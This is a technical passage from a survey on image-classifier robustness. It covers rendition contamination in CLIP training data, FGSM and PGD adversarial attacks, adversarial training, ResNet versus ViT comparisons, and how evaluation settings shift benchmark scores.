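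ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not good measures of how much a model depends on the background. Elisha and colleagues note that renditions and sketches often have plain backgrounds or none. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning a ViT-B to ignore backgrounds raised its accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet-A, but by only 3 on ImageNet-R and less than 1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 33.8% on ImageNet-R and 35.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, so both tests were still difficult for an ImageNet-trained model in 2026.

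### When a rendition is new to the model

Renditions test generalisation only if the model has seen few of them in training. The first clear warning that this condition might fail came from a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs and their hashtags, with about 1,000 times as much labelled data as ImageNet-1K. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture without this pretraining, and no augmentation method came close to that improvement. The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives the improvement as 37.5%, but the two error rates differ by 33.3 points.

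Hendrycks and colleagues did not take this as proof that more data makes models robust. Instagram contains plenty of artwork, which nobody had removed from the training set. Without access to the images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model. They also doubted that the amount of data explained the result, because ImageNet-21K, which mostly excludes renditions, gave only a tiny gain.

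Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation directly with CLIP. Earlier work had removed LAION images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and other test sets, and CLIP still did well after training on the rest. But the reduced training set still contained other drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that at least 6.4% of its images were renditions.

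To remove renditions as a category, they first labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or unclear, mainly by surface detail. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and set them strictly, so that about 98% of the images they accepted would be correctly classified. The classifiers selected about 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and about 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from a version of LAION with 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images in LAION are renditions by this strict standard, and about 14% by a looser one. For the ImageNet-1K training set, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%, or between about 5,000 and 15,000 images.

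Next, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 from scratch, each on 57 million images but with different mixtures. The scores below are averages over several test sets. The photograph column includes the ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-A, and the rendition column includes ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art and drawings from the DomainNet collection. They had first used their classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from each test set.

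| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs did not fall. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy (second row), so most of the drop came from the missing renditions rather than from a general loss of variety caused by selecting only clear photographs. The drop was similar for training sets between 4 million and 57 million images, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular size.

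The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets and 17.8% in the cleaned ones. Some of its apparent success came from photographs and unclear cases in the original sets. The other two models scored about the same on both versions, so the cleaning did not simply make the tests harder for every model.

The experiment covers only one architecture and one training method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold more widely because earlier work found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training images, not from its captions or training objective. That is plausible, but they did not run the same experiment with a ResNet-50 or with a ViT trained on labels.

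In a comparison of ResNet-50 and ViT, the kind of pretraining data matters more than the number of images. ImageNet-21K adds millions of photographs but few renditions, so the styles in these tests are still mostly unfamiliar to a ViT pretrained on it. CLIP's training data includes millions of drawings and artworks. Its higher score shows that it can recognise renditions, which may be all a user needs, but not that it learned to do so from photographs.

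Models learn something about renditions from photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to training sets of different sizes, the models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

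## FGSM: small pixel changes computed from the model's gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the model's loss. At low strengths, people can hardly tell the altered image from the original.

FGSM is a white-box attack because it computes its images from the weights of the model under test. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs.

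### Deriving the method

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its label. The loss $J(x,y)$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$.

For a small change, the loss is approximately linear:

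$$J(x+\delta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. This gives the FGSM change and the increase in loss that it should produce:

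$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{predicted increase} = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|.$$

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, finds all the $g_i$ in one pass, so FGSM takes very little compute. After adding the change, the attacker clips any value outside the valid range.

An invented example shows why such small changes matter. Suppose the average size of $g_i$ over the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image is 0.001, and epsilon is 1/255, which is one grey level. The predicted increase in the loss is then

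$$\frac{1}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001 \approx 0.59.$$

This multiplies the probability of the correct class by $e^{-0.59}$, or about 0.55. A probability of 90% falls to about 50%, and changing the pixels by a second grey level would lower it to 28%.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the loss, because most of the terms in the sum would cancel. If every pixel value moved one grey level up or down at random and every gradient had size 0.001, the loss would typically change by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than under FGSM. Noise therefore has to be much stronger than an FGSM change to raise the loss as much.

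### The linearity argument

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is closer to the opposite. Consider a single linear unit with weights $w$. Its response to the altered image is

$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top\delta.$$

If $\delta = \epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the response grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For a fixed per-pixel limit $\epsilon$, this increase is proportional to $n$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one even in a linear model.

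Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a fast attack designed for linear models should therefore work on deep networks too. They tested this on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an epsilon of 0.25. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change that epsilon allows. It raised the error of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

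On ImageNet, FGSM changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with an epsilon of 0.007. This was one grey level on GoogLeNet's input scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, so comparing epsilons without checking the scale can be misleading.

These results support the claim that near-linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable, but they do not show that the loss stays linear over the whole range of permitted changes. If it did, no attack with the same epsilon could beat FGSM, yet several easily do on ImageNet.

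### Why one step is not enough

The gradient describes the loss only at the original image. As the pixels move, the gradient changes, and some pixels may need to move the other way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by computing a new gradient before each of its small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range.

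Accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which can be much lower. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared the two attacks at an epsilon of 0.062, or about 16/255. Each attack used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so every model started at 100% accuracy. BiT-M models are ResNets pretrained on a larger dataset.

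| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Still correct under FGSM (%) | Still correct under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3 | 60.9 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 82.0 | 27.9 | 0.0 |

Under FGSM alone, ViT-B/16 looks about twice as robust as ResNet-50, and the largest BiT-M looks five times as robust. But PGD fooled all of them on every image. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs are no more secure than convolutional networks against an attacker who knows the weights. That is right for this epsilon, but the PGD results cannot rank the models because they all scored zero. Comparing them under PGD requires an epsilon small enough that the attack fails on some images.

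PGD can also miss failures, and its result depends on the number and size of its steps, so researchers often use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for training and testing robust models, lists the four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the model's true robustness, but usually much tighter than FGSM's.

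### Gradient masking

A model can also do well under FGSM because its gradient is useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a model rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original image. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy, although changes that push pixels over a rounding threshold can still fool the model.

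PGD fails on this model for the same reason, so taking more steps does not always expose masking. Square can expose it because it needs no gradient. BPDA, another attack, computes the gradient after replacing the operation that masks it with a smooth approximation. Mahmood and colleagues ran BPDA to check whether self-attention masks gradients in ViTs. ViT-B/16 classified 7.3% of images correctly under BPDA and 0.0% under PGD. The PGD result is the clearer evidence against masking, since an attack that relies on gradients could not fool a model every time if the gradients were useless.

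A defence can also look strong because the attacker did not account for it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, altered 1,000 images with PGD at 4/255 and then compressed them as JPEGs before classification. Compression cut ResNet-50's error from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. They then repeated the attack with a method that accounts for such processing when computing the gradient. Error after compression rose to 85.4% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% for ViT-B/16, so most of ResNet-50's apparent protection disappeared.

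### ResNet and ViT at one grey level

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ResNets and ViTs with an epsilon of 1/255, which is small enough that the models still classify some images correctly after PGD. They ran PGD for eight steps of one eighth of a grey level each. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel value reaches the limit only when all eight steps move it in the same direction, so this is a fairly weak version of PGD.

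The table shows accuracy on 1,000 validation images, including those that a model misclassified before the attack. In the ResNet names, "x3" means three times the usual number of channels.

| Training data | ViT and ResNet | FGSM: ViT (%) | FGSM: ResNet (%) | PGD: ViT (%) | PGD: ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 30.6 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-1K only | ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 31.5 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
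| ImageNet-1K only | ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 27.8 | 23.6 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-1K only | ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 16.0 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
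| ImageNet-21K pretraining | ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| JFT-300M pretraining | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| JFT-300M pretraining | ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| JFT-300M pretraining | ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| JFT-300M pretraining | ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 17.9 |

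With ImageNet-21K pretraining, whether the ResNet or the ViT is more robust depends on the attack. The ResNet does better under FGSM in all four pairs, while the ViT does better under PGD in three pairs and ties in the fourth.

With 1,000 images, the scores have standard errors of up to 1.6 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The general pattern is more reliable, with the ViT doing better relative to the ResNet under PGD than under FGSM in 11 of the 12 pairs. However, the paired models are not closely matched in size. ResNet-152x4 has about three times as many parameters as ViT-L, and ViT-B has about twice as many as ResNet-101x1. No pair includes a standard-width ResNet-50.

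Bhojanapalli and colleagues think the likely cause is the ViT's patch embedding, the single linear layer that processes each whole patch. One gradient through this layer can produce a pattern coordinated across 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels, which would make one step unusually effective. PGD's repeated steps can build coordinated patterns against a ResNet as well, so the ViT's disadvantage disappears. The paper did not test this explanation, for example by replacing the patch embedding and retraining the model.

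Experiments by Aldahdooh and colleagues give it some indirect support. They included hybrid models, which add finer local processing to a ViT, usually by changing how it turns the image into patches. At 1/255, the hybrids resisted FGSM better than the plain ViTs and the convolutional networks did. Under PGD they had no general lead, and some did worse than ResNet-50. This would be expected if the plain patch embedding is a weakness mainly against single-step attacks, but the hybrids also differ from plain ViTs in other ways, including training data.

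Among the plain models, ViT-L/16 was more robust to FGSM than ResNet-50, which was more robust than ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Under PGD at the same epsilon, ViT-S/16 was the most robust model of all, ResNet-50 was about as robust as ViT-L/16, and ViT-B/16 was still less robust than ResNet-50. The reversal between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 is in the same direction as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet-21K results.

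These results are too narrow to support Aldahdooh and colleagues' summary that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. Their ViTs were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their ResNet-50 was not. Their ViT-S/16 unusually has 8 layers and 49 million parameters, more than twice as many parameters as the usual ViT-S, so its result may not apply to the usual ViT-S, which is the model closest in size to ResNet-50.

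When FGSM and PGD results disagree, the PGD result deserves more weight because it is closer to the worst case. Under PGD, ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K resist small pixel changes better than ResNets, but pretraining on larger datasets narrows or removes the difference. Even the most robust model in the table keeps only a quarter of its answers correct when pixel values change by a single grey level.

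### Do altered images transfer between the two families?

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial images. An adversarial image transfers if it also fools a model other than the one used to compute it. If every image transferred to every model, researchers could use one saved set of FGSM images as a fixed test, like ImageNet-A.

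Adversarial changes of one grey level barely transfer between ResNets and ViTs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues applied the PGD changes computed for one model to the other, using models pretrained on JFT-300M. Images made for a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while images made for a ResNet lowered a ViT's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Testing a ViT on FGSM images made for a ResNet would therefore make it look nearly immune. ImageNet-A photographs, by contrast, are hard for ViTs as well.

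Transfer is more common when the changes are larger. Mahmood and colleagues took images that both models in a pair classified correctly, altered them to attack one model with an epsilon of 0.062, and counted how many the other model misclassified. For each pair, they reported the result of the most successful of three attacks.

| Images made for | Tested on | Share that fooled the second model (%) |
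|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-M-R50x1 | 55.3 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ResNet-50 | 24.7 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ViT-B/16 | 9.8 |

Images made to fool the ViT also fool ResNet-50 more often than images made for ResNet-50 fool the ViT, as was the case with pixel changes of one grey level. Aldahdooh and colleagues found the same asymmetry with black-box attacks. They suggest that these attacks mostly disturb local features, on which ViTs depend less.

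Low transfer must come partly from differences in training, not only from the difference between convolution and self-attention. BiT-M-R50x1 is a ResNet with 50 layers, but only 24.7% of the images made for it fool the ordinary ResNet-50. At 16 grey levels, some images may fool the second model simply because they are visibly noisy.

Because transfer is low, one possible defence is to keep one model of each kind and pick one at random for every image. If an attacker prepares images for ViT-L/16 alone, all of them fool the ViT, but only 26.3% fool a large BiT-M, so the attack succeeds about 63% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues designed a stronger attack that adds the gradients of both models at each step and weights the ViT's gradient by its attention map, which shows the parts of the image that influence it most. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, so an attacker who knows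 both models' weights can usually find one change that fools both.

The mixture did help against RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the mixture's accuracy was 32.1 percentage points higher than a single model's.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on images altered to fool it. In its general form, the training procedure looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change:

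$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. They recompute the altered images throughout training because the changes that fool the model depend on its current weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on the original and altered images. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, this cut the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM images. This fits the calculation above, in which random changes mostly cancel and so rarely produce a difficult case.

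A model trained only against FGSM may learn to resist that single-step attack and nothing else, so that it scores well under FGSM while its accuracy under PGD collapses. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite earlier work that found this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in ViTs.

In March 2025, Mao and colleagues compared adversarially trained models on ImageNet. They used AutoAttack with an epsilon of 4/255 on 5,000 validation images. They trained the models themselves, except where noted in the table.

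| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with FGSM by others | 55.62 | 26.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.51 | 41.04 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 67.65 | 41.72 |
| ViT-S/16, trained by others | 66.50 | 35.50 |
| ViT-S/16 | 66.43 | 39.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.64 | 43.04 |
| Swin-B | 75.05 | 47.42 |

Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

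Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack for both families. Without it, Aldahdooh and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classified about 1% of images correctly under PGD at the same epsilon. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 11 points below the usual 76.1%, and it still gets almost two thirds of the attacked images wrong. The benefit also didn't extend to ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the standard one.

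ViT-S/16 beats ResNet-50 by 4.3 points under AutoAttack and is also slightly more accurate on clean images. Mao and colleagues see this as a sign that adversarially trained ViTs are superior to convolutional networks. However, they trained the convolutional networks for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) with only random crops and flips, and the ViTs for 300 epochs with a different optimiser and heavier augmentation, including Mixup and CutMix. A ViT-S/16 trained by others is only 0.6 points ahead of ResNet-50, so changing the training recipe for ViT-S/16 made almost as much difference as changing the architecture. EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, also beat both versions of ViT-S/16. The table shows that adversarial training works at least as well for ViTs as for ResNet-50, but not that self-attention explains their lead.

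### Does more training data help?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers clean accuracy, so ordinary training on more images would be a useful alternative if it gave similar protection. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration, fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

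Based on the fitted line, increasing the training data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the attack's success rate only from about 36% to 23%. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more images.

These figures do not apply to FGSM or PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues use "adversarial" broadly, and their attacks are random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and ImageNet-R renditions. None of these uses the model's gradient or limits the change to each pixel. A model that resists all of them can still fail when an attacker uses its weights to compute the change.

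Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results at one grey level are more relevant but mixed. They conclude that pretraining on larger datasets improves adversarial robustness. Pretraining on either ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M raised accuracy under PGD for the ResNets and ViT-L/16. For ViT-B/16, accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% with ImageNet-1K alone to 10.3% with ImageNet-21K and 5.4% with JFT-300M, even though clean accuracy rose from about 78% to 86%.

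## Evaluation settings that change the scores

Two papers can report different scores for the same model on the same test without either being wrong. Any one of the evaluator's choices can change the score by several points: which checkpoint to use, how to prepare the images, which outputs to count and which version of the test to run.

### Checkpoint

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights. PyTorch's documentation lists a clean accuracy of 76.130% for the original set and 80.858% for the newer one. The architecture is identical, so the 4.7-point gain comes entirely from the new training recipe described in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*. Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of classification models by using sota recipes and primitives*, a copy of a torchvision development thread, lists a version of that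 recipe with 600 epochs, random distortions, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing.

Code that requests torchvision's best available weights currently loads the newer set, but PyTorch warns that this may change, so the same script can load different weights after a library update. Modern training recipes also vary. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) alone proposes three for ResNet-50, with 100, 300 and 600 epochs.

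Newer weights can do worse on unfamiliar images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new torchvision weights of 20 architectures. The new weights had higher clean accuracy, but for some architectures the old ones did better when the researchers reused the networks' features to recognise new classes. That task differs from the five tests, so the old weights might also do better on those tests, but won't necessarily.

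ResNet-50 checkpoints with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely on corrupted images, so clean accuracy does not identify a checkpoint. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) lists several such checkpoints. The standard one scores 76.13% on clean images and averages 41.59% under corruption, while a version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 75.82% and 58.29%. Schneider et al. reported 39.2% under corruption for the standard model, about two points lower, although the weights are probably the same. The gap likely comes from a different set of corruptions or a different way of producing them.

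For ViTs, the most important thing to know about a checkpoint is its pretraining. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy by six points in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments, but lowered its accuracy under PGD in Bhojanapalli and colleagues'. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, tested four base-size ViTs on the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions. Their accuracies were 53.4% for a ViT-B with a supervised recipe called AugReg, 44.4% for DeiT-B, 43.7% for a fine-tuned CLIP model and 42.8% for a model first trained to fill in hidden patches. (All four ran with a speed-up that drops redundant patches, which cost DeiT-S 1.4 points.)

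Cha and colleagues give the exact model names in timm, a popular library of image models, which makes their work easier to repeat than most. Readers can identify the pretraining data from the longer name of their CLIP model, but not from `vit_base_patch16_224`. Reporting the full checkpoint name, or a checksum of the weights file, would remove this ambiguity.

### Preprocessing

PyTorch documents a fixed preprocessing procedure for the original torchvision weights. It resizes the image to 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, scales the values to between 0 and 1, and normalises each colour channel. For a square photograph, the crop keeps 77% of the area. The recipe in the Lightrun copy resizes to 232 pixels instead, so the crop keeps 93%. The wider crop shows more of the background and makes the object about 9% smaller, which could matter on ImageNet-A,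 where many objects are already small. Applying the first procedure to files that are already 224 pixels wide enlarges them and then cuts off their edges.

Many checkpoints do better at a higher resolution than the one used in training. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and tested at 288. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that raising the resolution from 224 to 320 pixels, without retraining, lifted the ImageNet-A accuracy of four modified ResNets from 11.8–14.0% to 19.0–22.3%. The paper attributes this to the small objects in ImageNet-A's images, which fits Li and colleagues' cropping experiments. The gain of 6 to 10 points is larger than the gain from most of the augmentation methods Hendrycks and colleagues tried on ImageNet-A.

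Normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. For torchvision's red channel these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 1 becomes (1 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 2.25. If a model was trained with 0.5 for both constants, the same value became 1.0 in training. Evaluating that model with torchvision's constants would more than double the contrast it was trained on, and its score would partly reflect this mistake.

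Zimmerli and colleagues gave each of their 36 models its own standard preprocessing. This avoids such mismatches, but it can give one model more pixels than another. Using one resolution for all models is also valid and removes that advantage, but it may be a size at which some models perform poorly.

### 200 classes or 1,000

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain 200 classes, while an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs. An evaluator can take the model's prediction from all 1,000 outputs or only from the 200 that match the dataset's classes.

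Suppose an ImageNet-A photograph shows an ambulance in a valley, and the model assigns 45% to "valley", 30% to "ambulance" and less to every other class. "Valley" is not one of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The model therefore predicts "valley", which is wrong, when all 1,000 outputs are counted, but correctly predicts "ambulance" when only those 200 are.

Restricting a model's outputs to the 200 classes in ImageNet-A can raise its accuracy but never lower it, because a correct class that scores higher than all 999 others also scores higher than the 199 that remain. Restriction also raises the accuracy of random guessing from 0.1% to 0.5%. Cha and colleagues state that they restrict the outputs on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so no outputs need to be excluded.

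Elisha and colleagues' ViT-B scored 33.8% on ImageNet-R and 35.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the ViT-Base that Murphy and colleagues used scored 59.2% and 45.4% before adaptation. The gap is about 25 points on ImageNet-R but only 10 on ImageNet-Sketch. Different pretraining could account for both gaps, and a difference in whether predictions were restricted to ImageNet-R's classes could have widened the gap on that dataset.

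The choice of clean baseline raises the same issue. Zimmerli and colleagues report an attack success rate instead of accuracy. Where they have no clean version of the altered images, they estimate it from a similar clean set:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy on the altered set}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

The share of a model's correct predictions that become wrong can be estimated from its relative drop in accuracy, but the result depends on the baseline. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 36.1%. This is a 61% drop from its 92.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, but a 53% drop from its usual clean accuracy of 76.1%. Zimmerli and colleagues checked the estimate on attacks where they had both the original and attacked versions of each image, and found it was too low by 3.1 points on average.

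### Versions of ImageNet-C

An evaluator can download Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C JPEG files or generate the corruptions in memory. Generating them in memory gives new noise and fog patterns and skips the final JPEG compression. Compression can smooth away some of the added noise but also adds its own damage, so it isn't obvious in advance which version is harder for a given model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines and specifies whose images and AlexNet errors it uses.

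mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, so the score depends on which AlexNet errors are used. If a second team's AlexNet makes 2% fewer errors on every corruption, ResNet-50's mCE rises from 76.7 to 78.3 even though its predictions haven't changed. Fischer and Alemi also report the plain average error, which doesn't depend on AlexNet.

Severity has a much larger effect. Cha and colleagues list DeiT-S's accuracy at each level, averaged over the 15 corruptions and with the speed-up switched on:

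| Severity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.4 |
| 1 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 59.1 |
| 4 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 38.0 |
| Mean of 1 to 5 | 56.4 |

The score is 38.0% when only severity 5 is tested and 56.4% under the original procedure. Without the speed-up, DeiT-S scores 39.4% at severity 5, almost the same as ResNet-50's 39.2% over all severities. A reader who missed the difference in severity would wrongly conclude that the two models are about equally robust.

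The number of images also varies. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, supplies a subset of 5,000 images per corruption. Cha and colleagues use subsets of this size for ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, but all 50,000 images for ImageNet-C. Murphy and colleagues' main comparison uses 512 images per corruption.

Finally, test-time adaptation methods update a model's weights on the test images as they arrive. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, one such method, EATA, raised a ViT-S's score from 38.1% to 52.7% at severity 5. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, distinguish between resetting the model whenever the corruption changes and letting it continue through all of them. Their method also uses the correct labels of a few test images. Scores from adapted models belong in a separate column from scores from fixed ones.

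### Epsilon in FGSM

FGSM scores depend on epsilon, and the same epsilon can mean different things. An evaluator may add the change to the pixel values or to the values after normalisation. If $\hat x = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ is the normalised value, then

$$\hat x + \epsilon = \frac{(x + \epsilon\sigma) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normalisation divides pixel values by $\sigma$, so adding $\epsilon$ afterwards changes the original pixel by only $\epsilon\sigma$. With torchvision's constants, $\sigma$ is about 0.225, and a nominal epsilon of 4/255 becomes 0.9/255, less than a quarter of the stated size. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it becomes 2/255. If a ResNet-50 uses the first constant and a ViT the second, the attack on the ViT is more than twice as strong, and a table listing 4/255 for both would not show this difference. Adding the perturbation to pixel values between 0 and 1, and normalising inside the model,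 avoids the problem.

The choice of starting images also changes the score. Mahmood and colleagues attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, and ResNet-50 still got 11.8% of them right under FGSM. Over all images, including the 25.5% it misclassified before the attack, its accuracy would be about 0.745 × 11.8% = 8.8%. The attacker's goal matters too. Fischer and Alemi's ImageNet attacks are targeted, meaning that they try to make the model predict one particular wrong class. This is harder than causing any mistake, so accuracy tends to be higher under targeted attacks.

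### Sampling error

Even with identical settings, a score depends on which images the test happens to contain. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently chosen images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Example | Accuracy (%) | Images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean validation set | 76 | 50,000 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1 | 30,000 | 0.28 |
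| ImageNet-A | 2 | 7,500 | 0.16 |
| One corruption, 5,000 images | 40 | 5,000 | 0.69 |
| One corruption, 512 images | 55.6 | 512 | 2.20 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. Averaging over 15 corruptions reduces the standard error less than averaging over 15 separate sets of photographs would, because every corruption uses the same photographs. The copied drawings in ImageNet-Sketch also make its true standard error larger than the formula gives.

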